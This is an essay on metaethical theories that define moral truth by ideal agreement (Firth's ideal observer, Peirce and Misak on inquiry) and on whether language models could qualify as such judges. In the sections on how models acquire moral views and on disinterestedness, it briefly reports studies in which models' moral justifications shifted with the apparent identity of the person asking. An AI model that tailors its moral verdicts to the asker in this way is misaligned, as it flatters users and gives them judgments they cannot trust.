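# Moral Truth as Ideal Agreement, and Whether AI Learners Could Reach It

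## What it means to define moral truth by agreement

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. "Lying is usually wrong" has the grammar of a factual statement, but no instrument detects wrongness, and people who agree on all the ordinary facts of a case can still disagree about whether something wrong was done. According to one family of answers, a moral claim is true when suitable judges would agree on it under ideal conditions. David Hume and Adam Smith held early versions of this view in the eighteenth century. Later versions came from American pragmatists and from philosophers who derive moral principles from an imagined contract.

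Until recently, the judges in these theories were humans or improved versions of them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now give moral verdicts on request and can revise them during an argument. So one can ask whether a group of AI learners (systems that form moral judgments through training and can revise them) could meet the conditions each theory's defenders set for the judges.

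### The general form

Most accounts in this family fit one form:

> A moral claim *p* is true if and only if every member of a group G, placed in conditions C and following procedure R, would come to accept *p* and keep accepting it.

G is the set of judges. C covers idealization, the changes made to a judge before the judgment counts, such as giving them full information or making them impartial. R is what the judges do once they are in C. They might imagine themselves in other people's places, bargain, or revise their principles and particular judgments in light of each other until the two fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Because the definition uses the word "would", the claim can be true even if nobody has ever been in C, and a whole population can accept *p* and be wrong because none of its members has met the conditions.

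The last clause, "and keep accepting it", is needed because a judge might accept *p* after hearing one good argument and drop it after hearing the reply. The philosopher Crispin Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, made this kind of stability precise. He called a claim "superassertible" if some state of information justifies it and it stays justified however much anyone enlarges or improves that information. Wright offered this as an option for moral truth, and preferred it to appealing to a final stage at which all the evidence is in, since there may be no such stage. His notion differs slightly from the form above because it concerns justification rather than acceptance, and a judge can keep accepting a claim forever out of mere stubbornness. C and R therefore have to rule stubbornness out.

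Three traditions define G, C and R differently. In ideal observer theory, which Roderick Firth set out in 1952, G is a single imagined judge, C is impartiality and knowledge of all the non-moral facts, and R is the judge's reaction. For Charles Sanders Peirce, whose view Cheryl Misak later extended to ethics, G is the open-ended community of inquirers, C is having all the relevant evidence, and R is inquiry. In accounts of idealized agreement, G is either all rational persons (Michael Smith) or everyone the matter affects (Jürgen Habermas), C is the absence of faulty reasoning or unequal power, and R is deliberation or open discussion.

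Ideal observer theorists need convergence, the process by which judges who start from different moral views come to accept the same claims. They need it even if they appeal to a single observer, who automatically agrees with itself. If two observers could both satisfy C and still react differently, the theory doesn't determine which reaction is correct until someone specifies which observer counts.

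### What the agreement does

The phrase "if and only if" leaves open which side explains the other. Under constitutive convergence, *p* is true because the ideal judges would agree on it. Under evidential convergence, the judges would agree on *p* because it is true and they are good at discovering moral truths, so their agreement is only a sign of a truth that does not depend on it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Christine Korsgaard, a leading defender of the constitutive reading, distinguishes two kinds of moral realist. A "procedural realist" thinks moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, while a "substantive realist" thinks the procedures are correct because they track moral truths that exist independently of them. The evidential reading allows that ideal judges could do everything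 right, all agree, and still be mistaken, at least in principle. On the constitutive reading, it makes no sense to ask whether they could be mistaken, because there is nothing beyond their agreement to be mistaken about.

David Wiggins put a link between truth and agreement into a formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." That runs from truth to agreement. To argue in the other direction, from agreement back to truth, one needs something more, namely that people would have been less likely to agree on X had it been false. In symbols, agreement supports X only if

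P(agreement on X | X is true) > P(agreement on X | X is false),

and the support is strong only if the gap is wide. Much of the argument over evidential convergence is about that gap. Michael Huemer takes the drift of many cultures toward liberal values as evidence of objective moral truth. Nathan Cofnas replies that self-interest, together with the social conditions for empathy that it tends to create over time, would have produced the same drift anyway, an exchange that Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, takes up. If Cofnas is right about the causes, the drift says very little about which values are correct.

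Predicting that people will agree does not commit anyone to either reading. A blog essay, *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, shows this with two pairs of philosophers. A Kantian who denies independent moral facts and a realist who believes in them could both expect all humans to reach the same ideals after enough reflection. A follower of Hume and a different sort of realist could both expect them not to, though they also disagree about what moral truth is.

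Predictions of agreement can also come true for reasons that no one would count in favour of the view agreed on. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of polygamy in the Mormon Church. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A shrewd observer in 1880 might have predicted this change, but it would not be constitutive convergence, because no one counts government pressure among the ideal conditions. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that reflection will bring people together in future. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot, in any direction, are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

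### Between realism and relativism

Moral realists hold that moral facts are what they are regardless of what anyone would think of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the idea with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever people think, and everybody could be wrong about it. Its price of $1,000 does depend on people, because it would be worth more if they all thought so. Realists think wrongness is like the diamond's composition. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim varies with the judge or the culture, so "stealing is wrong" might be true when one person says it and false when another does.

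Realism and relativism answer different questions, one about whether moral truth depends on attitudes and the other about whether it varies. Someone who believes that each social caste has its own duties, and that this is just how the universe is, would be both a realist and a relativist. The constitutive view is normally the reverse, making moral truth depend on attitudes but keeping it the same for everyone once G, C and R are settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Firth's theory in this category, along with Ronald Milo's, in which the choices of imagined rational contractors fix the moral facts. Firth called his own theory objectivist because no ideal observer has to exist for it to be true. Many realists would find that too weak. They want independence as Cuneo defines it in *Moral Stance-Independence*, which excludes dependence on anyone's attitudes, including hypothetical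 ones.

One motive for giving up the stronger kind of independence is that independent moral facts seem to explain so little. Wright contrasts them with the ice on a frozen pond. The ice explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish cluster at the bottom, why a walker slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. It is hard to name anything comparable that happens because an obligation exists, unless somebody first recognises it. Wright also notes that many people can make no more sense of a moral quality beyond any careful thinker's reach than of a joke that is funny although no human could ever see the humour. If that is right, tying moral truth to what careful thinkers would accept loses nothing that anyone understood.

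The other motive is practical. John Rawls, who brought the term "constructivism" into moral theory in 1980, worried about political disputes in which each side claims to hold the only true view and accuses the other of failing to see it. A shared procedure gives the parties an alternative to trading that accusation. It also keeps much of what people want from objectivity, because current opinion can still be wrong, reformers can be right before anyone listens to them, and there is an answer to look for.

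Despite these advantages, the definition is open to an objection, because for any action we can imagine endless beings who would disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives drunken Vikings and zealous samurai as examples, and raises the question of why anyone should care more about an ideal observer's reaction than about theirs. One reply is to make the judge an improved version of the person who has to act, because people presumably have some reason to care what they themselves would think if they knew more. But two people's improved selves may disagree, in which case the definition leads back to relativism.

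### Factory farming, with G, C and R changed

One example is the claim that factory farming, which means raising animals in large numbers and close confinement, is wrong. The scale alone makes it worth settling whether this is true, since about 200 million chickens are slaughtered every day, according to Forethought.

In the first version, G is all adult humans, C is full information, and R is argument until nobody has anything new to say. Some people now reject the claim because they are mistaken about how farms treat animals or what a chicken can feel. Information would change their minds, but not the mind of someone who knows all this and thinks a chicken's pain counts for very little. Because the form requires every member of G to agree, one such person is enough to keep the claim from being true.

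A defender of the claim may therefore add to C a requirement of impartiality among all creatures that can suffer. The holdout must then either change sides or fail to qualify as a judge. But the dispute was mostly about whether to be impartial across species. If C required impartiality only among humans, the answer could easily go the other way. Defenders of the constitutive view must justify their choice of C without relying on the resulting verdict, and this is a weak point of the view in general.

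Changing R has effects just as large. If the judges are self-interested people bargaining over rules, they would restrict farms only where farms harm people, for instance through disease or polluted water, because chickens have no part in the bargaining. If the same bargainers did not know which species they would belong to, they would probably ban the practice. The result of reflective equilibrium is harder to predict. A person who thinks it wrong to cause great pain for small benefits, and also thinks cheap chicken is fine, could resolve the conflict by revising either belief.

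G could instead include everyone the practice affects. That would include chickens, which cannot accept or reject a moral claim. Forethought's researchers observe that many oppressed groups won better treatment through protest and persuasion, and that chickens will never organise or strike. If animals count as members, humans (or perhaps AI systems) must answer on their behalf, and what the group agrees on then depends heavily on who those proxies are.

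The judges may also never agree. Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, suggests that people with all the relevant information and no faults of reasoning might still disagree about eating animals killed instantly and painlessly. Wright lists the moral status of animals among disputes that may not require an error on either side. On the general form, the disputed claim is then not true, since some judges reject it, and its denial is not true either, since others reject that. A defender can accept that neither is true, or say that each is true for the judges who accept it, which is relativism. Davis prefers to say that one side is mistaken in a special sense, even though ideal judges might never agree which, but this means dropping the requirement that they all converge.

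### How language models come by their moral views

Developers make a language model in two stages, the first of which is pretraining. They start with a network that has billions of adjustable numbers and a very large body of text, including web pages, books and computer code, cut into short pieces called tokens. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that came next would have had a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The text includes many sermons, court reports, novels and quarrels, and a network that predicts what people write after the word "betrayed" has learned something about how they judge betrayal. Earlier studies cited in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that this kind of statistical learning can produce general moral categories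 in a model without explicit moral teaching. Other studies cited there found models whose moral justifications shifted with the apparent identity of the person asking, so the categories may not amount to a stable moral outlook.

In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further to behave as intended. Typically, people or other models write sample answers and rate the model's own, and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. This stage can change which verdict a model gives on a contested question and how firmly it gives it. If ten models from ten companies all answer that factory farming is wrong, they may agree because the answer is correct and they reason well. But they probably learned from much of the same text, and the companies may have rewarded much the same answers.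 Such shared training is a common cause, a source that produces agreement whether or not the shared view is true. People who grew up in the same town may also agree because of shared influences, though few of them learned from sources as similar as the models' training text. If shared training explains all of the models' agreement, the other nine answers add no evidence for the view beyond what the first provides.

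## The ideal observer: what the judge must know, feel and ignore

Roderick Firth offered his 1952 theory as an account of what moral statements mean. He held that calling an act wrong means that any ideal observer would react to it in a particular way, for instance with disapproval. He wanted the analysis to be "absolutist", meaning that it should contain no words, like "I" or "my people", whose reference changes with the speaker. If "wrong" meant "I disapprove of it", a vegetarian and a butcher who argue about meat would each be describing their own feelings, and both could be right. On Firth's analysis, they are making incompatible claims about the same observers. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory as a way to explain how people with different moral attitudes can disagree.

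### Firth's six conditions

Firth's observer is omniscient about non-moral facts. It knows what happened, what everyone intended and what the consequences will be. Its knowledge cannot include moral facts, because its reactions have to determine those. Firth considered requiring it to know only the relevant facts, but rejected this because it would make the definition circular. In his view, a fact is relevant to an act when knowing it would change an ideal observer's reaction, so relevance cannot be used to define the observer.

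The observer must also be omnipercipient, meaning it can imagine all these facts at once, as vividly as if it were perceiving them. Firth noted that moralists have often blamed crimes on a lack of imagination, and people may treat strangers worse than their siblings partly because they cannot picture a stranger's joys and sorrows as clearly. To judge factory farming, an omnipercipient observer would have to imagine life in a crowded shed from a chicken's point of view.

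A disinterested judge does not favour any person or thing merely because it is that particular one. She fails this condition if she goes easy on a defendant because he is her son, but not if she thinks all parents should put their own children first. A dispassionate judge is free of emotions directed at particular individuals, such as jealousy and personal hatred. Firth also left love and compassion off his list of the judge's traits. *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018) quotes a passage in which he allowed that they might make someone a better person, but thought that what they contribute to moral judgment comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them.

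The observer is consistent if it always reacts the same way to the same act. It is "normal" if it resembles an average human in every respect that the other conditions do not specify.

Firth wrote that any plausible description of such an observer would be a "partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, objects that such an observer is too far from human sensibilities for anyone to know its reactions or feel bound by them. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, answers the worry about knowledge. People can predict how a bat will behave without having echolocation, and they can likewise predict an ideal observer's reactions without sharing its powers. One method he suggests is to look at people who were well informed and unusually good. Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933, treated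 the suffering of the poor as important and, as far as anyone knows, never considered the motion of comets. It is hard to see why knowing more would have changed her mind about the poor. The method helps less with factory farming, on which well-informed and decent people still disagree.

### If two observers disagree

Richard Brandt, who accepted much of Firth's approach, objected in 1955 that two observers might satisfy all of Firth's conditions and still react differently. Normal people vary in temperament and upbringing, and the conditions don't remove this variation. Brandt had studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona, whose children sometimes caught birds and played with them on strings so roughly that few of the birds lived long. He looked for a factual belief that would explain why the adults tolerated this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but did not find one. If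 upbringing can shape a reaction that no further fact would change, two fully informed and impartial observers could reach different verdicts because they were raised differently.

Brandt's remedy was to make the theory relativist, so that a moral statement concerns the reactions of a certain kind of observer, and the kind can vary with the speaker. Firth did not adopt this remedy, and his method gave him a way to resist it. He had found his conditions by asking what people think makes someone a better judge of moral questions. If some trait leads two observers to react differently, one can ask whether it makes someone a worse judge and, if so, add a condition that excludes it. But a philosopher who keeps adding conditions until the observers agree risks making them agree by definition.

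Ideal observers may still disagree about some acts even if they meet every condition that anyone can justify. On Firth's view, those acts would be neither right nor wrong. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, draws the moderate conclusion that moral questions have objectively correct answers if all ideal observers would agree on them, and otherwise do not. There might then be a correct answer about whether slavery is wrong, but not about whether it is wrong to kill animals painlessly. We can't tell from Firth's six conditions how many questions all ideal observers would agree on, so his followers have to establish convergence case by case.

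### Whether one mind could know it all

Brandt also thought that Firth asked for more knowledge than a judge needs. He proposed that an observer need only know the facts that would change its reaction. Firth answered with a case about a broken promise. Suppose the observer learns that a man has married, but does not know that he was engaged to somebody else. Learning of the marriage doesn't change the observer's reaction, so Brandt's test counts it as irrelevant, even though the marriage broke the promise.

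Campbell repairs the test by having the observer consider each fact alongside different combinations of the others. Let R(A) be the observer's reaction when it knows exactly the facts in a set A. In effect, a fact f is relevant if and only if

R(A ∪ {f}) ≠ R(A) for at least one set A.

When A includes the engagement, adding the marriage changes the reaction, so the marriage counts as relevant. The test also works when either of two facts would be enough on its own. If a husband's gift of lilies makes his wife both smile and laugh, either effect might be enough for the observer to approve. Removing only one would then change nothing, but each is still relevant because adding it changes the reaction when the other is absent.

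The notation works only if nothing but the contents of A matters. If the reaction also depends on the order in which the observer learned the facts, R(A) has no single value, and a fully informed observer could react in more than one way. For a humanlike mind, order probably does matter. The philosophers who pressed this point were mostly writing about well-being, especially the view that what is good for a person is what she would want if she fully understood every life open to her. David Sobel (1994) considered two ways she might get that understanding. She could live the lives one after another and keep her memories, but then the earlier lives would change how she experienced the later ones. Someone who has already lived in a modern city cannot find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known anything else. Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the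 next and recover all the memories at the end. The earlier lives would then not affect the later ones, but she would have to compare lives that had looked good from very different points of view, and it is unclear which point of view she should use.

J. David Velleman identified a related gap in 1988. The same fact moves people differently depending on how they represent it. For example, a table of mortality figures and a film from inside the shed might report the same deaths, and neither is the neutral version. In a 1995 paper (reviewed in Norlin 1995), Connie Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and that an adviser who had absorbed every possible life might have changed too much for its wishes to have that connection. She also argued that people always see things from a particular psychological perspective, and that there is no good reason to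 believe in one privileged perspective for assessing all the others.

These objections also apply to omnipercipience. Firth's observer avoids the question of order by imagining everything at once, but this requires one mind to simultaneously take up the outlooks of a believer at prayer and someone who finds prayer absurd.

Campbell responds by dropping omnipercipience. He has a friend who loathes beetroot but still buys him beetroot chips, because the friend cares about him and knows he enjoys them. The friend doesn't need to imagine the taste. An observer who cares about everyone's welfare needs to know only how much each experience adds to welfare or takes away from it, which Campbell expects a completed neuroscience to reveal. Such an observer would not have to live or imagine every life, provided that it is possible to know how an experience affects welfare without having or imagining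 it. But Firth could not adopt this answer without making his observer care about people's welfare, which he had deliberately avoided.

### Why the observer approves

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The same question arises about an ideal observer. If it disapproves of factory farming because factory farming is wrong, its verdict is only evidence of the wrongness. Ideal observer theorists usually take the constitutive view that, as Kawall puts it, acts are right because of the observer's attitude towards them.

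They then have to explain what the observer reacts to, and the natural answer is non-moral features of the act, such as the amount of pain. The reaction then has a cause and need not be a whim, but nothing makes it the correct reaction to those features. If ideal observers had been indifferent to pain, causing it would not have been wrong. Firth's requirement that the observer be normal makes this less alarming, since normal humans do mind pain, but it gives no reason to think that minding is better than not minding.

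David Enoch asked a related question in *Why Idealize?* (2005): if attitudes make moral claims true, why improve the attitudes first? Idealization usually makes sense because it helps people track something. A shopkeeper zeroes the scales before weighing flour because zeroed scales are more likely to show the flour's weight, which doesn't depend on the scales. A realist can justify full information and impartiality in the same way. But someone who thinks the observer's reactions constitute moral truth can't, because on that view there is no independent fact for the reactions to track. They could reply that idealization is needed to get plausible verdicts, since actual people approve of terrible things, but that would fit the theory to the verdicts without a principled reason. Enoch's question is just as hard for Michael Smith to answer, since he appeals to full rationality instead of an observer.

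Sobel replied that information helps people to have attitudes towards things as they really are. In Bernard Williams's example, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. Telling him makes his attitude to the glass fit its contents, and this explanation doesn't assume that gin has value independent of what people want. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply works best when the idealization consists of information. It does much less to justify disinterestedness, because removing a mother's attachment to her child would not give her a more accurate view of what she wanted.

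A different reply compares moral terms with colour terms. Even if being red only means looking red to suitable viewers, people have good reason to ignore how things look under a sodium lamp, and they don't need a theory of viewer-independent redness to do so. But people largely agree on what counts as good light, whereas the parties to the dispute about factory farming disagree about what impartiality requires, so they have no settled practice to appeal to.

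Ben-Moshe finds a motive for idealizing in Adam Smith's moral psychology. Smith thought people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. They notice that the neighbours who judge them are often misinformed or have a personal stake, so they imagine a spectator with neither fault. On this account, the standard grows out of something people already want. But wanting to deserve praise seems to mean wanting to meet a standard that actual praise may not reflect. Enoch could ask whether the word "deserve" reintroduces the independent fact.

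### Describing the judge without assuming the answer

Anyone who specifies an ideal observer therefore faces a dilemma. If they describe the observer in purely non-moral terms, it may be unclear why its reactions matter more than those of other imagined observers. Using moral terms makes the reason clear but assumes part of what the theory was supposed to explain.

It is hard even to tell which kind of description one has given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "bias" and "prejudice" are loaded terms, because they suggest that whatever the judge leaves out should be left out. Someone who asks for a judge with no bias against chickens, for example, has already decided that caring less about chickens is a bias. Requiring "adequate consideration" of everyone's interests also goes beyond formal impartiality.

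Kawall considers an observer who is virtuous as well as omniscient. We can easily see why we should listen to such an observer, but Kawall acknowledges that the proposal needs an independent account of the virtues. Campbell makes the observer benevolent, which he defines as caring impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. This definition uses no obviously moral terms, but it settles a great deal, and Campbell acknowledges that the result is a form of utilitarianism. He also acknowledges that he is revising the ordinary concept of moral value, and he chooses the observer's traits partly to account for the importance of welfare. He thinks his observer and Firth's have nothing in common, except perhaps a certain kind of rationality. On Campbell's version, chickens count because they are conscious, so the definition of the observer would already settle most of the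 argument over factory farming.

Ben-Moshe accepts that his account makes some assumption about morality, but he tries to keep it minimal. He argues that people associate morality with impartiality, even slaveholders when they settle disputes among themselves. He leaves open who must be treated impartially and lets knowledge and sympathy widen that group. His example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton drew on his experience of living among Africans to contradict false beliefs about them. He also described the voyage as captives would have seen it, many of them afraid that their captors meant to eat them.

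Slaveholders already accept the starting point, so a critic of slavery can use it without begging the question. But it is less clear how far the widening should go. Ben-Moshe's universal spectator considers all the *people* an action affects. The sympathy of someone like Newton might or might not extend to chickens, and any rule about where it ought to stop would itself be a moral rule.

### How AI learners compare

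In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) compared imagined software with Firth's observer. A user who cares about animal welfare would tell the program, which would then gather facts about farms and restaurants and recommend a place to eat. It could also work out the user's principles by asking questions. Experts would add basic filters so that it never advised acts such as killing or stealing.

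Giubilini and Savulescu gave up Firth's absolutism. Their advisor's advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so two users can receive opposite advice without either program having made a mistake. They cite Brandt's view that a relativist theory can keep most of the features Firth wanted. Although they reject moral relativism, they think the advisor would be a practical first step away from it, because users who see what their principles lead to may revise them. But without the claim that all observers agree, the advisor's verdicts cannot make anything true for everyone. It helps people apply their values and checks the values themselves only through its filters. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, similarly aim to correct ignorance, confusion and bias in human moral judgment, and use kidney transplant allocation as their test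 case.

Language models differ from this advisor because they already have moral views from their training, so one can ask how they would do as judges. They are not omniscient. A model may know more about farming, law and animal physiology combined than any one person does, but it makes mistakes, and its training text stops at some date. However, researchers can give fresh copies of a model the same facts in different orders, or leave one fact out, and compare the verdicts, which nobody can do with a person. They could use such experiments to apply Campbell's test of relevance and to examine Sobel's worry about order.

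Omnipercipience is harder to assess. A model can draw on all of a long document about a case at once, which covers part of what Firth had in mind. It is unclear whether it can vividly imagine pain, since it has learned from descriptions of pain and nobody has settled whether such systems experience anything. If Campbell is right that a judge needs only care and knowledge of welfare, this gap may not matter, but one would still have to establish that the model cares.

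As for disinterestedness, models have no children, wages or farms to protect, but training can still leave them with something that works like partiality, perhaps towards the user or the developer. The studies mentioned earlier suggest this happens, since models' moral justifications shifted with the apparent identity of the person asking.

Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor is dispassionate because it does only cognitive work, though it could tell a user when anger or compassion is appropriate. Language models learned from text written by angry, grieving and frightened people, so emotional wording might sway their verdicts whether or not they feel anything. Some critics of Firth object that a judge without emotions would be a bad one. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that an emotion's function is what matters. Disgust, for example, can quickly flag a possible moral violation, and they think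 software could perform such functions more reliably. But checking whether it did would require a way to tell which flags were correct, which is a moral question.

Consistency is easier to measure, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how demanding it is. The paper tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same ability with small changes, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged about 86% when they had to get all four questions in a group right in four runs, for a total of sixteen correct answers.

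A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all sixteen right only 0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 61% of the time. The measured figure is higher because a model's errors cluster on particular questions, some of which it gets wrong every time. Across the 18 models, these constant errors account for roughly half of the shortfall, and answers that varied from run to run account for the rest. Firth's condition concerns the variation, since an observer that always had the same mistaken reaction would still be consistent.

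These figures don't measure moral inconsistency, because none of the questions was about morality and 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Individual people also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the basic questions correctly. But one kind of error could easily carry over to moral cases. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given. A model that has read about a famous moral dilemma thousands of times may also give the familiar verdict after the facts have changed.

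### "Otherwise normal"

Firth requires the observer to be otherwise normal. Without this requirement, the observer might know every fact, picture every experience, favour nobody, feel no jealousy and never change its responses, yet have no tendency to approve or disapprove of anything. Firth left compassion off his list, so his observer's objection to torture has to come from the ordinary human traits that the other requirements leave in place, presumably including some dislike of suffering.

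This condition may decide the verdict on factory farming. Disinterestedness rules out favouring particular individuals, but not favouring humans over chickens in general, because that preference is not about any particular human. Many people have this preference, so an observer with ordinary human psychology might accept the farms, while an equally informed and disinterested observer with a different psychology might condemn them.

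AI learners lack much of human psychology. They do not feel hunger, and they did not grow up depending on parents. In Adam Smith's account, people develop a conscience by imagining how others see them and wanting to deserve their praise. Post-training rewards a model for answers that people prefer, which is closer to teaching it how to win praise than to making it want to deserve it.

Taken strictly, the condition rules out AI learners as ideal observers, however much they know. They might still predict well what ideal observers would think, as Kawall believes people can. Their agreement would then be evidence of how ideal observers would react, but it would not make a moral claim true.

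One could instead read "normal" loosely, and require only that the judge react as an average human would. Language models might come close to this, because they learned from an enormous record of human reactions. But what counts as normal varies between societies. Adam Smith remarked that manners admired as polite in Russia would seem barbaric at the French court. Post-training also moves a model towards reactions its developer prefers, so the developer partly decides what is normal for the model.

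Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor does not need to be normal because its user is, and the two together can satisfy the condition. But the user supplies the values, so someone who does not care about chickens would get well-researched advice on where to buy the cheapest ones.

Dropping the condition would admit AI learners with whatever dispositions their training gave them. It would also admit any other possible mind that is informed, impartial and calm, including minds that like the thought of pain, and such a varied group would agree on almost nothing.

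## The end of inquiry: beliefs that no further experience would overturn

Ideal observer theorists look for the right verdict by describing an ideal judge. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, put hardly any conditions on the judge. He asked how people come to hold a belief, and whether anything outside them could make them give it up. On the view that grew out of his work, a true belief is indefeasible, meaning that no further experience or argument would overturn it, however far inquiry went.

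### Four ways of settling a belief

Peirce thought of a belief as a habit that guides how someone acts when the occasion comes up, and of doubt as an irritation that people struggle to get rid of. He called that struggle inquiry. *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) compares four ways of ending it.

Someone who uses the method of tenacity holds on to an opinion and avoids anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case its fallacies changed his mind about free trade. Peirce did not call such people irrational, because they never set out to be rational. He thought their method fails because they live among people who think differently, and in some saner moment it will occur to them that those people's opinions may be as good as their own.

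Under the method of authority, an institution settles opinion for everyone. It teaches the approved doctrine to the young, keeps people ignorant of reasons to doubt it, and frightens or kills those who dissent. Peirce thought this method had worked far better than tenacity. But no institution can regulate opinion on every subject, and some will notice that people in other countries and ages have held different doctrines, and realise that they would have believed something else if they had grown up elsewhere.

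People who give up force and simply talk may adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason", which Peirce took to mean whatever they are inclined to believe. He called this the a priori method and gave a moral example. A man consults only his conscience and concludes that polygamy is licentious. He then learns that many Hindus resist Christianity because they think Christians treat women immorally. No government imposed either opinion, but he can't help seeing how much such feelings depend on accident. Peirce compared this kind of inquiry to the development of taste, which follows fashion. The same suspicion applies to reflective equilibrium if people bring only their existing inclinations to it.

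People who use the method of science let their beliefs depend on something that their thinking cannot affect, and that affects, or could affect, everyone. Science is also the only one of the four methods that people can get wrong by the method's own standard. A state that suppresses heresy clumsily can judge its success only by its own opinion, whereas a chemist who follows a bad procedure can discover through further experiments that it was bad. A follower of authority does answer to something outside himself, but that authority is another person or group with opinions. Only scientific inquirers answer, as a whole community, to something outside the community.

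### From fated agreement to indefeasible belief

A year later, Peirce (1878), in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, used this method to explain truth. Scientists might measure the speed of light in different ways, such as from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, from the transits of Venus, or by the methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but move closer together as each scientist's method improves. Peirce thought all scientific research was like this. He wrote that the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is what this opinion represents.

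Peirce's view seems to make reality depend on what people think. He replied that it does not depend on what any finite number of people think. Humans might perversely all accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the species lasts. The claim would still be false, and if another species later arose with the ability and disposition to investigate, it would eventually reach the true opinion. So Peirce's inquirers need not be human. Firth's requirement of normality tends to exclude AI learners, but Peirce would require only that they really investigate.

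The philosopher Cheryl Misak thinks the 1878 wording caused much of the resistance to Peirce's view. Misak (2002), in *C. S. Peirce on Vital Matters*, prefers a version from his later writings. On that version, if people inquired into a true belief as far as they fruitfully could, it would withstand doubt, and no recalcitrant experience or argument would overturn it. (Recalcitrant experience is experience that goes against a belief and does not depend on what the inquirer wants or was taught.)

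Each change of wording avoids an objection. "Fated" sounds like a prediction, and inquiry might stop early because of a war or because everyone lost interest. "Would" doesn't imply that inquiry will continue. The later version also doesn't require a final day on which all the evidence is in, which Wright doubted would ever come. It depends on how well a belief holds up rather than how many people share it, so a consensus produced by exhaustion or fear doesn't make anything true. But "would" introduces another problem, the conditional fallacy, because carrying out an inquiry can change the facts it is about.

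Misak offers the later version as a "pragmatic elucidation" (quoted in *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy*), an account of what the concept of truth does in practice, and not as a strict definition. On this account, people who call a belief true commit themselves to defending it if challenged, expecting it to survive further evidence, and giving it up if it does not. A strict definition would instead state the necessary and sufficient conditions for truth, and a single truth that no inquiry could reach would refute it.

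This view resembles Wright's superassertibility, but Wright thinks truth can consist in different things in different areas, such as correspondence to facts in science and superassertibility in ethics. In *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, Misak (2026) objects that this lets critics say that only correspondence is real truth and that ethics has only a substitute. In her view, chemists and people deliberating about morals both aim at beliefs that nothing would overturn, and differ only in how they test for them.

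Following David Wiggins, Misak holds that agreement is a mark of truth only if the best explanation of the agreement depends on the belief's being true. Otherwise it is merely what Wiggins calls a "chorus of agreement". For example, Misak believed that the virus that causes covid was rare in Lethbridge, Alberta, on July 10, 2020. If the best explanation of her belief is that the virus was rare there, the belief was aimed at truth, but if she believed it only because she wanted to visit her parents, it was closer to wishful thinking.

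This qualification moves her away from constitutive convergence, the view that agreement makes a belief true. For her, the agreement has to come about because of how things are. But she isn't a typical realist either, because she sees no sense in a truth that goes beyond the best belief anyone could have.

### What moral experience would be

Peirce wavered about morals. In his 1898 lectures, he argued that people should follow instinct and custom on "vital" matters and leave truth to science. According to Misak, he was angry at the time with his friend William James, who had asked him to lecture on "vitally important" topics instead of logic. Misak builds on a later remark, from a 1911 manuscript, in which Peirce described good morals as the behaviour people would come to approve if they studied right behaviour for long enough.

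To do so, she has to say what moral beliefs are tested against. Peirce used "experience" broadly, for anything that forces itself on people and stops them from believing what they like. Even mathematicians have experiences in this sense, as when they add a line to a diagram and find a relation they did not expect. Moral experience could include being humiliated, feeling unwanted sympathy, or meeting an argument one cannot answer. For example, a farmer who is sure that hens don't mind their cages might spend a night in the shed mending a fan and find, against her wishes and interests, that she can no longer believe it.

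Her upbringing may still have partly shaped her reaction. Someone raised like the Hopi adults Brandt studied might have mended the fan and slept well. It is therefore hard to find a moral experience that fully meets the definition of recalcitrance. Misak can answer that perception in science also depends on training, and that further experience corrects it. But scientists usually agree on which further experience would correct it.

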